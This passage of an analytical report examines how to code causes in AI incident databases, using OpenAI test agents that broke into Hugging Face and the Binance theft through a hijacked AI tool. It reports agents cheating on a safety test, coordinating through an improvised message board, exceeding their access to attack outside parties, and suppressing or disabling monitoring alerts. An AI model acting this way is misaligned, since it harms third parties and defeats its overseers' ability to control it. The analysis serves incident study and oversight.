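OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert on 27 June led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board, and staff advised that the run could continue. Responders might have treated another alert in July the same way. The agents' written reasoning, which referred to a "swarm" and to attacking a third party, would probably have alarmed people more than unusual network traffic did, but the problems in rows 6 and 8 still have to be fixed together. OpenAI has since told responders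 to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer passes the but-for test but does not deserve a row. Most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating, but they continued because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check. If they had known this, they would probably have submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone. But correcting that belief would make it easier to cheat on a safety test unnoticed, and nobody would want to prevent a break-in that way.

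### Competitive pressure and the label left over

The checklist entry for competitive pressure is "unknown". In its accounts, OpenAI attributes the reduced safeguards to the purpose of the test and does not mention rivals. California alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety, but an allegation is not enough to change the entry.

If only one cause is allowed, the label has to be *malfunction*, or the domain "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Misuse fits badly because no person used the agents to attack Hugging Face. But malfunction covers only row 1 and perhaps row 3, and leaves out the deployment context: the decision to test without the usual safeguards, the missing monitors and the advice not to stop.

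### The lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It is also asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Newsday, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

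Some of the complaint overlaps with what OpenAI has admitted, so a coder has to separate the two.

| Claim | Who makes it | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| On-call staff advised on 27 June that the run need not stop | OpenAI | Documented, row 8 |
| The message board's significance was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible in early July | OpenAI | Company's account, not independently checked |
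| OpenAI ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped | California | Alleged |
| OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and the test environment flawed | California | Alleged; relevant to blame |
| OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California | Alleged; mostly concerns other incidents |

The second and third claims could both be true, since staff may have seen signs that their leaders did not. OpenAI's blog post says some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while its technical report, published the same day, says they "could have". Both wordings support a causal link, so the difference doesn't affect row 8, but it matters a great deal for negligence, which belongs in a separate field.

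Even if California proves that OpenAI knew about the danger, the entries for "harm intended?" would still be "no", as they are for the staff who switched off the refund agent's approval step. The record would instead need to include evidence of what staff knew and when.

The complaint also gives a reason to doubt one of the repairs, adding monitors. Newsday reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure, from early October, that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, adding monitors would help less than the later experiment suggests, at least against agents that can access them.

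Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Iowa's Attorney General, describing the concerns of a coalition of states, accused OpenAI of having "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company. These statements blame OpenAI's management more than its model. A database that recorded only a malfunction could not record that criticism, whether or not it is justified.

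### The EU report and the Commission's questions

In early September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report, but that report was about a different event. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, it was about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so Hennis doubts that the AI Act required a report. The Commission did not disclose when it received the report or which provision OpenAI filed it under.

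Herbosch notes that OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face events to the Commission's AI Office, but a disclosure is not necessarily a formal serious-incident report. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about a third, recently discovered incident, "RubyGems", and was in contact with OpenAI about it, but that the company had not submitted a formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). A single "reported to regulator" field would hide these differences, so the record needs at least the incident, the kind of report and the date.

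The AI Office judged the voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests concern the Hugging Face incident and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that some lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

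According to Uuk, the Commission wanted to know by November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The answers about changed practices could provide evidence for rows 5 to 8. The number of incidents depends on how the companies count them. OpenAI could treat the events from May to July as one long incident, or as a series that includes the message board, the crash, the attack on Hugging Face and the attack on its own systems.

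Hennis notes that the EU's code of practice also uses the term *near miss*, which does not appear in the AI Act. Under the code, near misses can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework. The unauthorised internet access in May and the crash in early July look like near misses. If coders record only completed harms, they will treat the two months of warnings as background to one incident and not count them.

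### The theft from Binance

The second case has a human attacker and a much larger financial loss.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the theft | Attackers prepare, partly through sham job interviews | Binance's investigation, as Futurism reported it |
| By late October | Attackers hijack one of Binance's own AI tools | Binance's investigation, as Futurism reported it |
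| Late October | Attackers steal about $6.3 billion | The Record |
| November | The FBI blames North Korea | The Record |

The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation. Futurism described Binance's findings in November. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to the victim rather than the attacker, and that the other steps needed no AI.

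A coder working from this coverage could fill in four rows, two of them only tentatively:

| No. | Factor | Actor | Deliberate act? | Harm intended? | When | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception, including sham job interviews | North Korean hackers, according to the FBI | Yes | Yes | Months before the theft | Binance's investigation | Medium |
| 2 | Hijacking of the AI tool | The same hackers | Yes | Yes | By late October | Binance's investigation, Segal | Medium |
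| 3 | Tool acts for the attackers | AI system | Unknown | Unknown | By late October | Inferred from row 2 | Low |
| 4 | Tool has access that is useful to a thief | Binance's staff | Unknown | No sign of it | Before the theft | Inferred from row 2 | Low |

The first two rows have the same actor and the same intention, but they are separate because they require different fixes. Better training might help people recognise a fake interview, but it would not limit what a hijacked tool can do. Confidence in both rows is only medium because the account comes from Binance, and a company that has lost billions has a reason to describe its attackers as patient and skilled. The FBI's attribution supports the "actor" column but not the claims about the tool.

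Row 3 may not be a malfunction. If the tool accepted commands it should have rejected, it malfunctioned. If the attackers took over an authorised account and the tool did only what that account was allowed to request, it worked as its designers intended, and the problem was in row 4. Logs of the tool's inputs and permissions would help determine which happened.

The checklist entry for competitive pressure is "not examined". Binance may have introduced the tool quickly to keep up with other exchanges or spent years on it.

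### Whether the Binance thieves needed the AI tool

Without the deception, the attackers would have needed another way in. Given their months of preparation, they might have found one, so the but-for answer for row 1 is "probably no theft in this form". The answer for the AI tool is less certain because it depends on whether the tool's access was essential to moving the money. If it was, there would have been no theft without the tool, but if the attackers could have used an employee's computer instead, they might have stolen the same amount without any AI.

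Even then, the tool would be a cause, because the attackers never used the alternative, just as the refund agent's customer never sent the backup jailbreak. A coder would record the hijacking and note that removing the tool might only have changed the attackers' route.

Segal's point is about what was new, which is a separate question from what caused the theft. An attack can depend on a familiar step, such as deceiving people, and might have succeeded without a new one. The AI tool shows what has changed since earlier thefts, but anyone trying to prevent the next one has to look at the older methods too, and these may well be easier to stop.

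A single-category scheme would label this incident *misuse*, or "Malicious actors" in MIT's domains. That label fits better than malfunction did for the Hugging Face incident, because people set out to steal, but it describes only rows 1 and 2. In a general cybercrime database, the incident might be listed under hacking or deception, possibly with no record of the AI tool.

### The remedies that each label leaves out

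| Incident | Forced label | Remedies it suggests | Remedies it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Malfunction | Retrain the model; stop rewarding cheating; teach agents to stop when a task is impossible | Stronger isolation; monitoring during tests; clear authority to stop a run; repairs at Hugging Face |
| Binance | Misuse | Pursue the thieves; train staff to recognise deception | Limit the AI tool's access; monitor its actions; test whether outsiders can hijack it |

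The plan OpenAI published after the break-in is a useful check on the first row of this table. It has four parts: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The label "malfunction" points mainly to alignment and gives little reason to propose the other three, although OpenAI's experiments suggest that safeguards and monitoring would have made a large difference.

Swapping the labels would not solve the problem. If the Hugging Face incident had stayed under misuse, as the first announcement suggested, investigators would have looked for a human attacker who didn't exist. Classifying the Binance incident as a malfunction might lead the company's engineers to repair the tool while the thieves continued to arrange job interviews.

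The two labels also make the incidents look more different than they are. With one label each, they count as one malfunction and one misuse, and deployment context isn't counted at all. If every cause mentioned is counted, deployment context appears in both, with high confidence for the Hugging Face incident and low confidence for the Binance theft. In both cases, the missing remedies concern what a company let its AI system access and who was monitoring it. Weighting the totals by money would skew them further, because the Binance theft would add $6.3 billion to misuse, while the Hugging Face break-in, which has no comparable published loss, would add nothing to malfunction.
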